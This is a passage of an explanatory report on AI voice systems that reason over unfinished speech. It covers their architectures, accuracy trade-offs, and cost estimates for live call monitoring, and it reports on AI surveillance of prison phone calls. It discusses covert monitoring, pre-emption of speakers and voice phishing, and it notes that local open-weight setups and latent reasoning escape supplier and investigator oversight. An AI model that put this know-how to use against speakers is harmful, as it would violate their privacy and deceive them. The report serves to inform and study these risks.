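# Misuse risks of AI systems that reason over unfinished speech: covert monitoring, pre-emption of conversations and live social engineering

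## What does it mean for a machine to reason over unfinished speech?

Most voice assistants wait for a person to stop talking before they work out a reply. A newer group of systems processes speech as it arrives, and some of them draw conclusions, look things up or answer while the person is still mid-sentence. Faster replies matter a good deal to people who rely on live captions, translation or spoken tutoring. The same ability could help someone listen in on a conversation, interrupt it or commit phone fraud.

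A call to a bank shows how reasoning over unfinished speech differs from waiting for the speaker to finish. *NVIDIA PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues) presents a speech model from the chip company Nvidia in the role of a bank employee. The model's written instructions include the reason for the call: the bank has declined a customer's $1,200 payment at a Home Depot in Miami because the customer normally shops in Seattle. Suppose the customer begins, "Hi, I'm down in Miami this week and my card…" At the word "Miami", a system that reasons as it listens can already conclude that the customer is travelling, that the payment is probably genuine and that the next step is an identity check. A system that waits would not have done anything yet. But the early conclusion may be wrong. If the sentence ends "…went missing on Tuesday", a thief probably made the payment, and the system has prepared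 for the wrong situation.

The customer's words up to that point are *partial speech*, the part of an utterance heard while the speaker is still talking. The *endpoint* is the moment the utterance ends, or the moment the system judges that it has ended, and the two may differ. "Reasoning" here means the intermediate steps that a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, can write out before it commits to an answer. These steps are *unspoken reasoning* if the people in the conversation do not hear them. In the bank call, a single line such as "customer travelling, verify identity" would count.

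### Three ways to build a voice system

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three designs that the company has used for ChatGPT's voice feature. The oldest is a chain of three separate models. The first transcribes the user's speech, the second, a large language model, writes a response to the transcript, and the third reads the response aloud. The models work one after another, so their delays add up, and the language model receives no information that a transcript cannot capture, such as tone, pace or hesitation.

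ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode replaced the chain with one model that takes in audio and produces audio, which preserves tone and speeds up replies. The model still relies on a small auxiliary program, a turn detector, to tell it when to start. The detector treats silence as the end of the user's turn, so a brief pause may fool it, as may background noise. If it guesses too soon, it cuts the user off, and if it guesses too late, the reply feels sluggish. The large model can do nothing until the detector has guessed. Uberti and Malkani (2026), both on OpenAI's technical staff, explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* why the company gave up on this arrangement. A *turn-based system* is a voice system that waits for the endpoint before it reasons or replies. The term covers both the chain and the single audio model with a detector.

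A *full-duplex system* takes in and produces audio at the same time. *Interaction Models*, the start-up Thinking Machines' announcement of its own model, gives the clearest account of the mechanics. The model repeatedly processes 200 milliseconds of incoming sound and generates 200 milliseconds of output. It doesn't have to wait for a turn to end, so it can talk over the user, as live translation requires, or interrupt to make corrections the user has asked for. GPT-Live also handles input and output continuously. According to OpenAI, it chooses many times each second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool.

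A tool here is outside software, such as a search engine or a booking service, and an *early tool call* is a request sent to it before the speaker has finished. Both companies also divide the work between two models. The model in the conversation passes anything difficult to a background model, keeps talking or listening in the meantime, and works the result in when it arrives. In Thinking Machines' version, the background model receives the full conversation, not just a single question.

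Full duplex and early reasoning often go together, but a system can have one without the other. *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the University of Pennsylvania that reasons early and speaks late. A *controller* is the part of a system, or the trained behaviour, that decides at each moment whether to wait, reason, speak or act. This system's controller may write down short thoughts while the user is speaking but may answer only after the endpoint. PersonaPlex, the model in the bank demonstration, has less time to deliberate. In the design that Roy and colleagues describe, a single model takes in the user's words as they come and begins its reply without delay. The distinction has some bearing on misuse, because someone who wants to analyse other people's conversations doesn't need a machine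 that talks, while a fraudulent caller needs one that talks fluently and at the right moment.

### Human listeners also start early

People think ahead while others are talking, and conversation would be very slow if they did not. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) used video recordings of everyday talk in ten languages to measure the gap between yes/no questions and their replies, and found strong similarities in timing. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 for Japanese speakers to 469 for Danish speakers. *Human turn-taking development* describes a later study of 24 languages with an average of only 59 milliseconds, while *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015)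 collects averages for English from several studies that run from 236 to 480. A fifth of a second is therefore a rough but useful estimate of the typical gap.

Planning speech takes much longer than that. A speaker needs at least 600 milliseconds to prepare one common word and about 1,500 to prepare the simplest sentence, so speakers must do much of the preparation before the other person stops. In *Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question*, Bögels, Magyari and Levinson (2015) looked for this overlap by recording the electrical activity of Dutch speakers' brains during a quiz. Each question had two versions, one with the decisive clue early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and one with "007" at the end.

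Volunteers answered the early-clue questions after 640 milliseconds on average, compared with 950 for the late-clue ones. The recordings also showed a distinct signal about half a second after the clue, which in the early version was on average about 2.4 seconds before the question ended. The signal was weaker in a second group of volunteers, who only had to memorise the questions. In the group that answered, it appeared to come from brain areas involved in producing speech. Bögels and colleagues conclude that listeners start to plan a reply almost as soon as they can retrieve it.

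Listeners do not always start planning a reply as early as they could. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) gives the example of a café customer who needs to hear little more than "What can…?" to have an order ready. It also describes an experiment in which participants could see from the start what they would have to say, yet mostly put off planning until their partner had nearly finished. One plausible reason is that listening and planning interfere with each other. Planning while someone else is speaking is slower and more prone to error, and Bögels and colleagues saw signs that attention moves away from the question once the listener has the answer.

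A system with two models may avoid part of this problem, since one can keep listening while the other works. Unlike a person's half-formed reply, which disappears if the person never uses it, the system's unspoken reasoning is text that the operator can store, search or read during the call.

Machines have come close to human timing. Thinking Machines measured an average delay of 0.40 seconds before its model took its turn, against 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's earlier GPT-Realtime-2.0 on its lowest reasoning setting. The shorter delay is within the range of English averages that Levinson and Torreira collected, while the longer one is well outside it. People notice long gaps, and Meyer points out that an unexpectedly long one can signal reluctance to accept a request.

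### From research models to the telephone

Full-duplex speech models reached the public over roughly two years. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) credit Moshi, which the research laboratory Kyutai introduced in 2024, with bringing in the capability. Moshi had one fixed voice and one fixed role. In February 2026, their paper *PersonaPlex* presented a model without either restriction. Its user describes the role in writing and supplies a sample of the voice. Nvidia's team started from Moshi's trained parameters and needed under 5,000 hours of further conversation, most of it synthetic, to make the model follow such instructions. Nvidia has released PersonaPlex as an *open-weight model*, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and retrain them, and Nvidia cannot supervise every later use.

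When Thinking Machines announced its model in May 2026, VentureBeat reported that it was not yet available to the public or businesses, and that the company planned a limited preview followed by a wider release later that year. OpenAI reached a mass audience sooner, starting to roll out GPT-Live to ChatGPT users worldwide on 8 July. By then, more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation.

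Two months later, on 10 September, OpenAI opened the model to outside developers. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announces support for telephone calls and a price of five cents a minute for the voice layer; developers choose the background model separately. Yelp, the review site, already uses GPT-Live to answer calls about reservations and food orders. A person who picks up the phone may now be talking to a full-duplex system without having opened an app or chosen to use such a system.

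Dessa is an even more recent model from Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App. The News International's *Block's Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026) reported on 24 October that Block trained this research preview from scratch on human conversation alone, with no text. According to Block's *Dessa*, the model runs on a high-end laptop. Conversations with it therefore need not pass through a company's servers, where an operator could watch for abuse.

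### The misuse concerns

In a May 2026 paper, Song and colleagues warn that reasoning over partial speech is a step towards systems that "monitor or pre-empt conversations without user awareness". They add that it "lowers the cost of real-time social engineering" and can produce an "asymmetric advantage against parties without comparable systems".

The first of these concerns covers two different acts. *Covert monitoring* is the analysis of a conversation without the knowledge of at least one speaker, though another speaker may know about it or even have set it up. *Pre-emption* means interrupting, acting on or altering what a person says before they finish saying it. It can be harmless, as when someone in one of Block's recordings forgets the title of a film and Dessa completes the sentence. A tool call that cancels a payment based on half a sentence is more serious, because the speaker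 may have been about to say the opposite.

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving something away. Its telephone form is *voice phishing*, a fraud in which the caller talks the victim into giving up money, access or information. *Asymmetric advantage* is broader and need not involve a crime. It is whatever one party to a conversation gains from a system that the other lacks, for instance when only one negotiator has a machine suggesting replies.

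Song and colleagues did not test any of this. Their experiments measure how accurately the controller answers spoken questions and how much reasoning it leaves until after the endpoint. They describe early reasoning as only "a step toward" monitoring and pre-emption, but they state their claim about the cost of social engineering without qualification, even though it most obviously needs figures. They also argue that their design limits misuse through a small *action space* (the complete set of things a controller may do) and a *format gate* (a rule that denies a model all other reward in training if its output breaks the required form or order of actions).

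The launch announcements of the commercial systems deal mostly with other risks. Thinking Machines trained its model to refuse forbidden requests in natural-sounding speech and to keep refusing them over long conversations. OpenAI focused its safety tests on subjects such as self-harm, violence and emotional reliance, but it also added safeguards against imitating real people's voices, which can be used for fraud. Block is offering early access to a small group of safety researchers, hoping they will find risks it has not anticipated.

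## How does a system decide what to think before the speaker has finished?

A system that reasons over partial speech must repeatedly decide when to start reasoning and what to do with its conclusions when more words arrive. The simplest designs reason at fixed time intervals. Others wait until the words so far carry enough meaning, and several pass the harder reasoning to a second model. The choice of design determines how much text about a speaker exists before they finish a sentence.

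### Reasoning in four-second steps

*SHANKS* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that cuts incoming speech into four-second chunks. The system only collects sound during the first chunk. It then gives that chunk to the model, with a marker meaning that the speaker has not finished, and the model starts writing unspoken reasoning about it while the speaker continues. At the end of the second chunk, the system stops the reasoning, complete or not, and gives the model the new speech. The model then writes a second passage of reasoning, drawing on both chunks and its first passage.

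The loop repeats until the speaker stops. A different marker then signals that the speech has ended, and the model writes one last passage of reasoning, then an answer. Only the answer goes to the component that produces speech. A ten-second request would run as follows.

| Time | Speaker | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 seconds | Says the first chunk | Has nothing to reason about yet |
| 4–8 seconds | Says the second chunk | Reasons about the first chunk |
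| 8–10 seconds | Says the third chunk and stops | Reasons about the first two chunks |
| After 10 seconds | Waits | Reasons about the whole request, then answers aloud |

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token budget for each passage is the chunk's duration multiplied by the number of tokens the model can produce per second. Chiang and colleagues put this budget at around 80 tokens a second, or 320 per chunk, for a seven-billion-parameter model running on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2020.

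A four-second chunk of speech holds about a dozen words, and the model can write roughly 240 words about them, if a token is worth three-quarters of a word, as it usually is in English. The estimate of a dozen comes from the spoken maths questions used in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (Shih, Raj and colleagues, 2025), which averaged 46 words in 15 seconds, or about three words a second.

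The reasoning lags behind the speech because the model receives nothing until a chunk is complete. The model can't use a word at the start of a chunk for almost four seconds, and it may take another four to write the passage that discusses that word. A word at the end of a chunk avoids only the first delay. Shorter chunks would reduce the lag but leave the model fewer tokens to reason with in each chunk, about 240 for a three-second chunk on the same chip.

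SHANKS does no early reasoning on speech shorter than one chunk. The bank customer's full sentence, "Hi, I'm down in Miami this week and my card went missing on Tuesday", has fourteen words and would take less than five seconds to say, so SHANKS would barely have started reasoning before it ended. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits people who talk at length and give their information in a sensible order.

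The head start can be large when the speech is long. In one test, a speaker describes a maths problem about petunias and sweet potato vines and then solves it aloud. The model worked out the number of each plant during the description and had the right answer by the end of the question, about 24 seconds in. It could then check the speaker's solution against its own. The same reasoning can prompt the model to interrupt or to call a tool early, and Chiang and colleagues tested both.

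The team needed fewer than 5,000 examples to teach this behaviour to Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model, for the maths task. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the sample reasoning from partial transcripts. A second version of SHANKS transcribes the speech and passes the text to a language model that cannot process sound. Someone with a transcription program and an open-weight model could therefore build something similar. The main drawback is the computing power it uses, since the model keeps writing even before the speaker's aim is clear, and much of what it writes may be useless.

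### How much of a question is enough?

If a system starts thinking at set times, its timing doesn't depend on what the speaker has said. In "What is the capital of France?", a listener can do nothing useful before the last word. If the speaker continues "…is it New York or Paris?", the listener has enough to answer at "France", halfway through the question. Shih and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Texas at Austin, devised a measure that captures this difference, called question completeness.

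The calculation starts with a question of N words for which the researchers already have a written chain of reasoning and an answer. A separate language model estimates how probable that reasoning and answer are when it has only the first p words of the question. X_p stands for the resulting probability distribution. X_N is the distribution when the model has the whole question, and X_0 the distribution when it has none of it. Completeness after p words is then:

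completeness(p) = 1 − D_KL(X_N || X_p) / D_KL(X_N || X_0)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The top of the fraction is the gap that remains after p words, and the bottom is the gap before the question began. Completeness is 0 before the first word and 1 after the last, but it can dip in between when a phrase breaks off awkwardly.

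Suppose the divergence is 8 before the speaker begins. If it has dropped to 2 by the sixth word, completeness is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. If it has dropped to 0.4 by the ninth, completeness is 1 − 0.4/8, or 0.95. That is the paper's threshold, and reasoning should begin at the first word that reaches it. The researchers chose 0.95 because, in examples they checked by hand, it matched their own sense of when a question was complete. They decided against starting at the biggest single jump in completeness because an important word can come early without being enough to answer the question.

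The formula contains X_N, so nobody can calculate it while the speaker is still talking. The researchers used it to prepare training examples. They took spoken questions with written reasoning, moved the start of the reasoning to the point where completeness reached the threshold, and trained Moshi, Kyutai's full-duplex model, on the results. In use, Moshi itself produces the marker that starts the reasoning. Song and colleagues describe the measure as a check that runs during the conversation, but *RetroThinker*, a follow-up by Shih, Peng and colleagues (2026), confirms that the model starts reasoning without it.

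Moshi learned to imitate good timing, but at first it tended to start too soon. With a lower threshold of 0.75, it began almost six tokens before the intended point, or nearly half a second at 12.5 tokens a second. Starting too soon can ruin the answer. One question described a friend who had just finished college and gave three guesses about what the friend would do next. The model began reasoning before the speaker reached the correct option, "get a job", and produced a remark about rivers flowing through valleys.

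A second round of training, which favoured reasoning that led to correct answers, cut the timing error to about an eighth of a second. It also taught the model to take in words that arrived after it had started reasoning. On the college question, the retrained model began at the same early point and still answered correctly.

### What an early start costs in accuracy

Reasoning of any kind greatly improved Moshi's accuracy. When it reasoned after the question had ended, its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 30.2% to 77.7%. Its accuracy on primary-school maths rose less, from 8.7% to 16.1%. But reasoning after the question keeps the speaker waiting. In one of Shih and colleagues' experiments, the average chain of reasoning for a maths question was 119 tokens long, which takes Moshi more than nine seconds to produce.

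Starting early reduced the wait, but every reduction lowered accuracy somewhat. For the same delay, using question completeness to decide when to start gave about four percentage points more accuracy on ARC-Easy than starting a fixed number of words before the end. The researchers then trained the model that used the 0.75 threshold to prefer short, correct reasoning. Its delay on ARC-Easy fell from 49 tokens to 12, or from about four seconds to one, while its accuracy rose from 62.8% to 65.4%.

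The paper reports a 70% cut in delay without loss of accuracy, relative to a model that already started early. The fast replies were still about twelve points less accurate than those of the version that waited for the whole question, which scored 77.7%. On the maths questions, the delay fell by only about a third.

### Triggers based on meaning

*LTS-VoiceAgent* (2026), by Zou, Miao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Meituan, makes the decision during the conversation. It adds a small program that reads the transcript, which updates every 200 milliseconds, and estimates whether the latest words complete a unit of meaning, such as a clause or a condition. If the score passes 0.65, reasoning starts. An "um" or a pause should not trigger it. The check takes about five milliseconds.

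To train the trigger, the team had GPT-4o mark such boundaries in 2,000 texts, checked the marks by hand and turned the texts into about 100,000 partial transcripts. Unlike question completeness, the trigger can run live because it doesn't need the end of a sentence or an answer in advance.

Once the trigger fires, a language model works in two roles at the same time. The "Thinker" maintains a short record with a corrected transcript, the main facts and a plan. The "Speaker" drafts a reply, using the plan from the previous round so it doesn't have to wait for a new one. If further speech changes the meaning, the system discards the draft and keeps the record.

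Zou and colleagues compared this with reasoning on fixed pieces of text and with reasoning at pauses, using the same eight-billion-parameter model throughout. The results below are for BigBench Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions. The delay is the time to the first token of the reply.

| When reasoning starts | Rounds per question | Rounds that new speech cut short | Accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
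| At fixed pieces of text | 80.7 | 98% | 54.5% | 0.21 seconds |
| At pauses | 6.3 | 75% | 55.2% | 0.21 seconds |
| At units of meaning | 2.1 | 10% | 71.9% | 0.21 seconds |
| After the endpoint, at length | 1 | None | 73.8% | 76 seconds |

On these questions, two well-timed rounds of reasoning came close to the accuracy of a model that waited for the endpoint and then reasoned for more than a minute. On VERA, a much harder set of maths and science problems, early reasoning scored 6.9%, against 18.5% for the model that waited. Early reasoning seems to work best when a few steps are enough, as is probably true of much everyday conversation. However, the tests used no real telephone calls, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their tests did not cover the full range of background noise, accents and multi-turn conversations.

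### Passing the work to a stronger model

A model that has to speak smoothly in real time is usually worse at difficult tasks than a text model. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which leading voice models completed 31–51% of customer-service tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-5 working in text. GPT-Live and Thinking Machines' system each use two models for this reason.

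Hu and colleagues, all at Nvidia, trained their voice model to produce a special token when a request needs outside help. The model then says something like "Let me pull that up", which gives the transcription about a second to finish. A larger text model receives the transcript, handles the request and returns a sentence for the voice model to repeat. The voice model produced the token for 92–97% of the requests that needed a tool. This design delegates only requests that need outside help, and it normally waits for the request to end.

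KAME, an earlier system that Hu and colleagues describe, refreshes the larger model's suggestions every 100 to 500 milliseconds throughout the conversation, and the voice model bases its speech on them. *Context Spanning* (2026) criticises this fixed schedule as a severe waste of computation because it calls the larger model regardless of what is happening in the conversation. JoyAI-VL-Interaction, one of the systems that *Duopra* (2026) surveys, chooses once a second whether to speak, stay silent or delegate.

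GPT-Live prepares for delegation before anyone has asked a question. Uberti and Malkani explain that when a voice session starts, the system also opens a session with the stronger model and loads the initial context into it, so the first request takes less time. It keeps that session ready for the rest of the conversation.

According to OpenAI's developer guide, outside developers can replace the background model with any model or service of their own. They can also build applications that act on fragments of the transcript before GPT-Live delegates anything. An application could check which appointments are free while the caller is still describing preferences, or look for wording that suggests confusion or frustration and adjust the conversation.

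A developer can add reasoning over partial speech to a voice model by sending the live transcript to a second model. The voice model's training does not limit what the second model does with the text, so a safeguard that covers only the voice model would miss that reasoning.

### Silent and spoken reasoning

Developers can choose whether people hear any of the reasoning. Qwen2.5-Omni originally spoke every word it generated. For SHANKS, Chiang and colleagues trained it to put its reasoning between two markers, and the system does not send anything between them to the speech component. GPT-Live offers developers a similar choice for the results of background work. According to OpenAI's guide, a "commentary" update is for the model to say aloud, while a "thinking" update can influence later replies without the model announcing it when it arrives.

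*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta that voices its progress. It begins once the user has finished speaking. A main model works through the problem in text, and a much smaller one turns selected points into short remarks. When asked how many fish had disappeared from a pond, the system first said it needed to work out the number, then gave the answer.

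On a set of spoken maths problems, the remarks cut the silent time during reasoning from 12.82 seconds to 0.36, while average accuracy fell slightly, from 88.5% to 87.6%. In a comparison of 50 cases, human judges preferred the talking version to the silent one 85.3% of the time. The remarks also delayed the answer by 4.3 seconds on average, because the system finishes its current remark even if the answer is ready.

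Progress remarks reveal very little of the reasoning. The instructions for producing the training examples limited each remark to ten words, and Ao and colleagues did not intend them to expose the full chain of thought. The remarks can still be useful to the listener. In one example, the model assumes that "64 seconds" in a question should be 64 feet and says so, which gives the user a chance to object. The user does, and the model corrects its calculation. The researchers offer the exchange only as an illustration, since their system cannot yet handle interruptions.

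Other designs show the reasoning on a screen or leave no readable trace of it. *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) gives the model a writing channel, visible to the user, that stays active while the user is talking. This channel would not help a person on the other end of a phone call, who cannot see the screen.

*The Silent Thought* (2026) instead uses latent reasoning, which happens in the model's internal numbers and never becomes text. Latent reasoning during the user's speech improved results on nearly all the paper's tasks. It would also leave an operator or investigator with no written record of the reasoning.

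### What the system holds in mid-sentence

At any moment, the system may hold a transcript of the speech so far, some notes on it, a plan and a half-written reply, and it may be running searches. All of this is provisional, including the transcript. The Thinker in *LTS-VoiceAgent* has to correct errors such as "sign" for "sine". Uberti and Malkani report that in GPT-Live, the newest message's wording, timing and attributed speaker can still change. OpenAI therefore keeps two versions of the conversation. A speculative one appears on the user's screen, and an authoritative one goes to the company's analytics once the words are final.

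Some guesses will concern words the speaker is about to take back. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, a person mentions three hours of television, then changes the figure to two. The Thinker had already noted the three, but it overwrote the figure and reached the correct answer, 36. A model that waited for the speaker to finish used the old figure and answered 12. Early reasoning can therefore handle a correction if the system updates what it has already written.

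Updating the notes does not undo work the system has already started. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user says "Thursday, not Friday", and the developer's application has to discard any results for Friday. It must also cancel unfinished work separately, because interrupting the voice does not stop the background model.

*RetroThinker* offers some evidence of how often a model revises its reasoning and why. Its version of Moshi marks each step of its reasoning as right or wrong and rewrites the wrong ones. In one question, a rug is five feet wider than a chair, and the chair's width, three feet, is given only later. The model first wrote that the rug was five feet wide, then corrected this to eight. Shih and colleagues sorted the revisions made by a version that started at 65% completeness. New speech accounted for 32% of them and the model's own logical errors for 23%. Another 42% changed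 nothing of substance, because the model had rejected a step without good reason.

A live system cannot rewind, so this model keeps its rejected steps in its text and writes the corrections after them. SHANKS also feeds all its earlier reasoning into each new passage. When a caller corrects "Friday" to "Thursday", the notes about Friday may remain in the text that the model uses next and that the operator can save.

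## Can such a system monitor people without their knowledge?

It can, but most covert monitoring does not require a system that reasons before the speaker finishes a sentence. Live transcription and an ordinary language model are usually enough, and both are cheap. Prisons, call centres and users of meeting software already rely on them.

Monitoring can be covert even when everyone knows they are being recorded. A caller who hears "this call may be recorded" may not know that software is rating her mood as she talks, or that a second company runs the software and keeps a copy of the call.

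### What live reasoning adds to a recording

A hidden tape recorder could already capture a whole conversation, including the pauses and the remarks people took back, but listening to the recordings took a lot of labour. Automatic transcription removed much of that labour by letting investigators search the text for a name or phrase, and a language model can now summarise a large archive of calls overnight.

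Live analysis makes monitoring faster. Suppose a prisoner awaiting trial tells a friend on the phone, "Make sure she doesn't get to court on Monday." Software that processes recordings in batches may find the sentence too late. Live transcription with a list of suspicious phrases could alert an officer within seconds. A system that reasons over partial speech might send the alert a second or two sooner, at "Make sure she doesn't…", when the threat is still a guess. That is too little time for an officer to use, so it would help only software that reacts on its own, for instance by cutting the line.

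An eavesdropper has little reason to hurry. On a set of questions that Zou and colleagues filled with hesitations and self-corrections, their early-reasoning system answered 62.6% correctly, compared with 76.3% for a model that waited for the speaker to finish and then reasoned at length. The slower model took about 51 seconds to start its answer, a delay that would ruin a conversation but that someone who is only listening can accept.

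A system that reasons while someone is still speaking produces notes, as often as every half-second with the controller that Song and colleagues trained. An operator could save these notes and delete the audio. An hour of uncompressed telephone audio takes up about 29 megabytes, while a page of notes takes up about three kilobytes, so the notes are much easier to keep for years.

The software's notes are also harder to dispute when no recording survives. A caller described as "probably lying about income" cannot show that the software misheard. But a language model could write the same note from a finished transcript, so this danger does not depend on reasoning over unfinished speech.

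A recording preserves words that a speaker takes back, but a system that reasons before the speaker finishes can also keep a conclusion it drew from them. If a caller says, "I was home by ten, no, eleven," the system's notes may include both times, and an investigator who reads them might mistake an ordinary correction for a lie.

Such a system can monitor people without making a sound. A tape recorder is silent too, but a voice assistant may be easier to overlook, since people expect it to be there and to say nothing most of the time. According to OpenAI, a GPT-Live session stays active, at the normal price, while nobody is speaking, so people in the room can't tell from the assistant's silence whether it has stopped listening.

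### Words that people typed but never sent

Web forms raise a similar problem in writing, because text can be collected before a visitor submits it. For *Leaky Forms*, a paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, Senol, Acar and colleagues sent an automated browser to 100,000 of the most popular websites, where it typed an email address into the forms it found but never submitted them. Tracking, marketing and analytics companies still received the address from 1,844 sites when the browser connected from the EU, and from 2,950 when it connected from the United States. On 52 sites, scripts that record a visitor's session also collected passwords, apparently by accident.

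Some customer-service tools let staff read a customer's message while the customer is still typing it. LiveChat, a chat program for businesses, calls this feature "sneak peek". Staff can look up an order or draft a reply early, much as voice systems reason over partial speech to respond sooner. A customer who types "I'd pay up to $400" and then deletes it may have weakened her bargaining position without knowing it.

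A typist reasonably assumes that deleted text is gone, but a speaker knows that the other person has heard a retracted remark. The comparison between typing and speech therefore fits best where the speaker is unaware of a second listener. A count like the one in *Leaky Forms* would also be difficult for voice products. The researchers could watch an email address leave the browser, but a cloud voice service has to send audio off the device anyway, and an outsider cannot see what the company's servers do with it.

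### The price of an hour

*Speech-to-text API pricing guide (2026)* (Foster, 2026) compares the list prices of nine providers on 17 November, including AssemblyAI, the transcription company that published the guide. Live transcription costs $0.20 to $1.02 an hour, and most services for recorded audio charge $0.12 to $0.38.

A language model then has to read the text. An hour of nonstop speech at three words a second contains 10,800 words, or about 14,400 tokens. OpenAI's *API Pricing* for mid-2026 lists GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, at $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written, and GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, at $5 and $30.

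The estimates below use the cheapest transcription in Foster's comparison. For the overnight summary, they assume that the model reads the whole transcript once and writes 1,000 tokens. For live monitoring, they assume that it reads 1,000 tokens at each check, enough for its instructions, its notes so far and the last minute of talk. It writes 100 tokens per check if it checks once a minute, or 320 if it checks every four seconds, the budget that Chiang and colleagues gave SHANKS for each chunk.

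| Method | Transcription | Language model | Total for one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, with one summary overnight | $0.12 | $0.02 | $0.14 |
| Live, with GPT-5.4 mini checking once a minute | $0.20 | $0.07 | $0.27 |
| Live, with GPT-5.4 mini reasoning every four seconds | $0.20 | $1.97 | $2.17 |
| Live, with GPT-5.5 reasoning every four seconds | $0.20 | $13.14 | $13.34 |

A human monitor paid the US federal minimum wage would cost $7.25 an hour, about 27 times as much as the once-a-minute check. Near-continuous reasoning with the stronger model costs more than the human monitor. At these prices, a buyer who wants to monitor many people cheaply would therefore choose occasional checks over reasoning every few seconds.

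A model that takes in sound directly can use tone as well as words. OpenAI counts ten tokens for each second of a user's speech, or 36,000 an hour. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (OpenAI, 2026) lists a price of $32 per million audio input tokens for GPT-Realtime-2, so processing an hour of speech once costs $1.15, not including the model's output. Each time the model replies, it also processes the earlier conversation again, mostly at a much lower price per token.

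Someone who runs an open-weight transcription model privately pays for a computer and electricity instead of an hourly fee, and no supplier could notice the monitoring. Mistral AI's *Voxtral Transcribe 2* offers a live model for $0.006 a minute, or $0.36 an hour, and also as a free download. The Decoder's *Voxtral Transcribe 2 offers speech recognition at $0.003 per minute* reports that the live model has a delay of under 200 milliseconds and supports 13 languages. Suppliers might miss covert monitoring even when they host the model. OpenAI's classifiers can halt a live session that contains harmful content, but an ordinary family conversation contains none, even when someone is secretly monitoring it.

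### Prison phone calls

American prisons have monitored calls with software for years. According to The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (2025), Leo Technologies began marketing Verus in 2017 as a tool that transcribes calls and flags keywords. In 2021, GCN described similar software that flagged calls in near real time. The big prison phone companies have since made AI monitoring a default part of their service.

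The US Federal Bureau of Prisons has chosen Verus for a five-year contract worth more than $106 million. According to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract*, the software is to look for things such as gang activity, smuggling and signs that a prisoner may be suicidal. The contract covers transcription, translation and search, all of which work on stored calls as well as live ones.

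Leo Technologies reports a total so far of 4.2 billion minutes of communications, or 70 million hours. At the $0.27 rate above, monitoring that many hours live would cost about $19 million. Paying people the minimum wage to listen would cost more than $500 million.

Securus, one of the largest prison phone companies, is testing a system that analyses calls live. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, told Scripps News in *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes* that the tool can spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". It alerts human staff, who examine the conversation. Securus says its monitoring has disrupted human trafficking, smuggling and gang activity, but it gave no specific examples of the AI's part in this. Wilkins reports in *Prisoners Alarmed to Discover That a Startup Is Training an AI* that the company trained one model on seven years of calls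 from Texas prisons.

Both people on these calls hear a notice about recording. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, told reporters that this amounts to "coercive consent", because prisoners have no other way to talk to their families. Rights advocates also object that prisoners never agreed to let the company train AI on their calls. If the notice mentions only recording, relatives would know that the line is not private but would not know about the analysis.

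The argument for monitoring is easiest to see in Ohio, where the legislature set aside $1 million for software to transcribe and analyse all prisoners' calls. Signal Ohio's *Ohio prisons to use AI to listen in on all inmate calls* reports that officials could already listen to any call but had too few staff to do it. Monitoring was to start at Ross Correctional Institution, where prosecutors say a prisoner killed an officer on Christmas Day 2024. One supporter in the legislature hoped the software would help stop the drugs behind a run of overdoses. Rory McBryde, a Michigan prosecutor who founded a monitoring company, described jailed domestic violence suspects phoning their partners to threaten them or talk them out of testifying. Detecting such calls quickly could protect those partners.

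The clearest evidence of harm concerns calls to lawyers, which are normally confidential. City investigators in New York found that Securus had inadvertently recorded about 324 such calls, out of some 700,000, between late 2020 and early 2021. In Maine, its systems recorded nearly 1,000 calls to lawyers at four county jails in about a year. Securus and the private prison operator CoreCivic paid $5.3 million to settle two lawsuits in Kansas. A federal judge dismissed the Maine suit because the plaintiffs had not shown that Securus meant to capture the calls.

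These failures came from recording and would have happened without any AI reasoning. AI makes them more serious because it turns confidential calls that might once have sat unheard in an archive into searchable text. Law enforcement agencies across Ohio will have access to the data. The lawmaker who chaired the House finance committee told Signal Ohio that he "assumed" the suppliers could screen out lawyers' calls.

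Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, said that Securus's software in New York had wrongly flagged Black and other minority prisoners at disproportionate rates, and that such tools have trouble with certain accents. If staff check only the calls that the software flags, they can end up scrutinising one prisoner over a misheard word and missing a threat made by another.

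Monitoring is expanding beyond what people say. Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior* describes one product that compares voices to detect when a prisoner uses someone else's PIN and another that continuously analyzes camera feeds for signs of emerging threats.

### Call centres, meetings and medical visits

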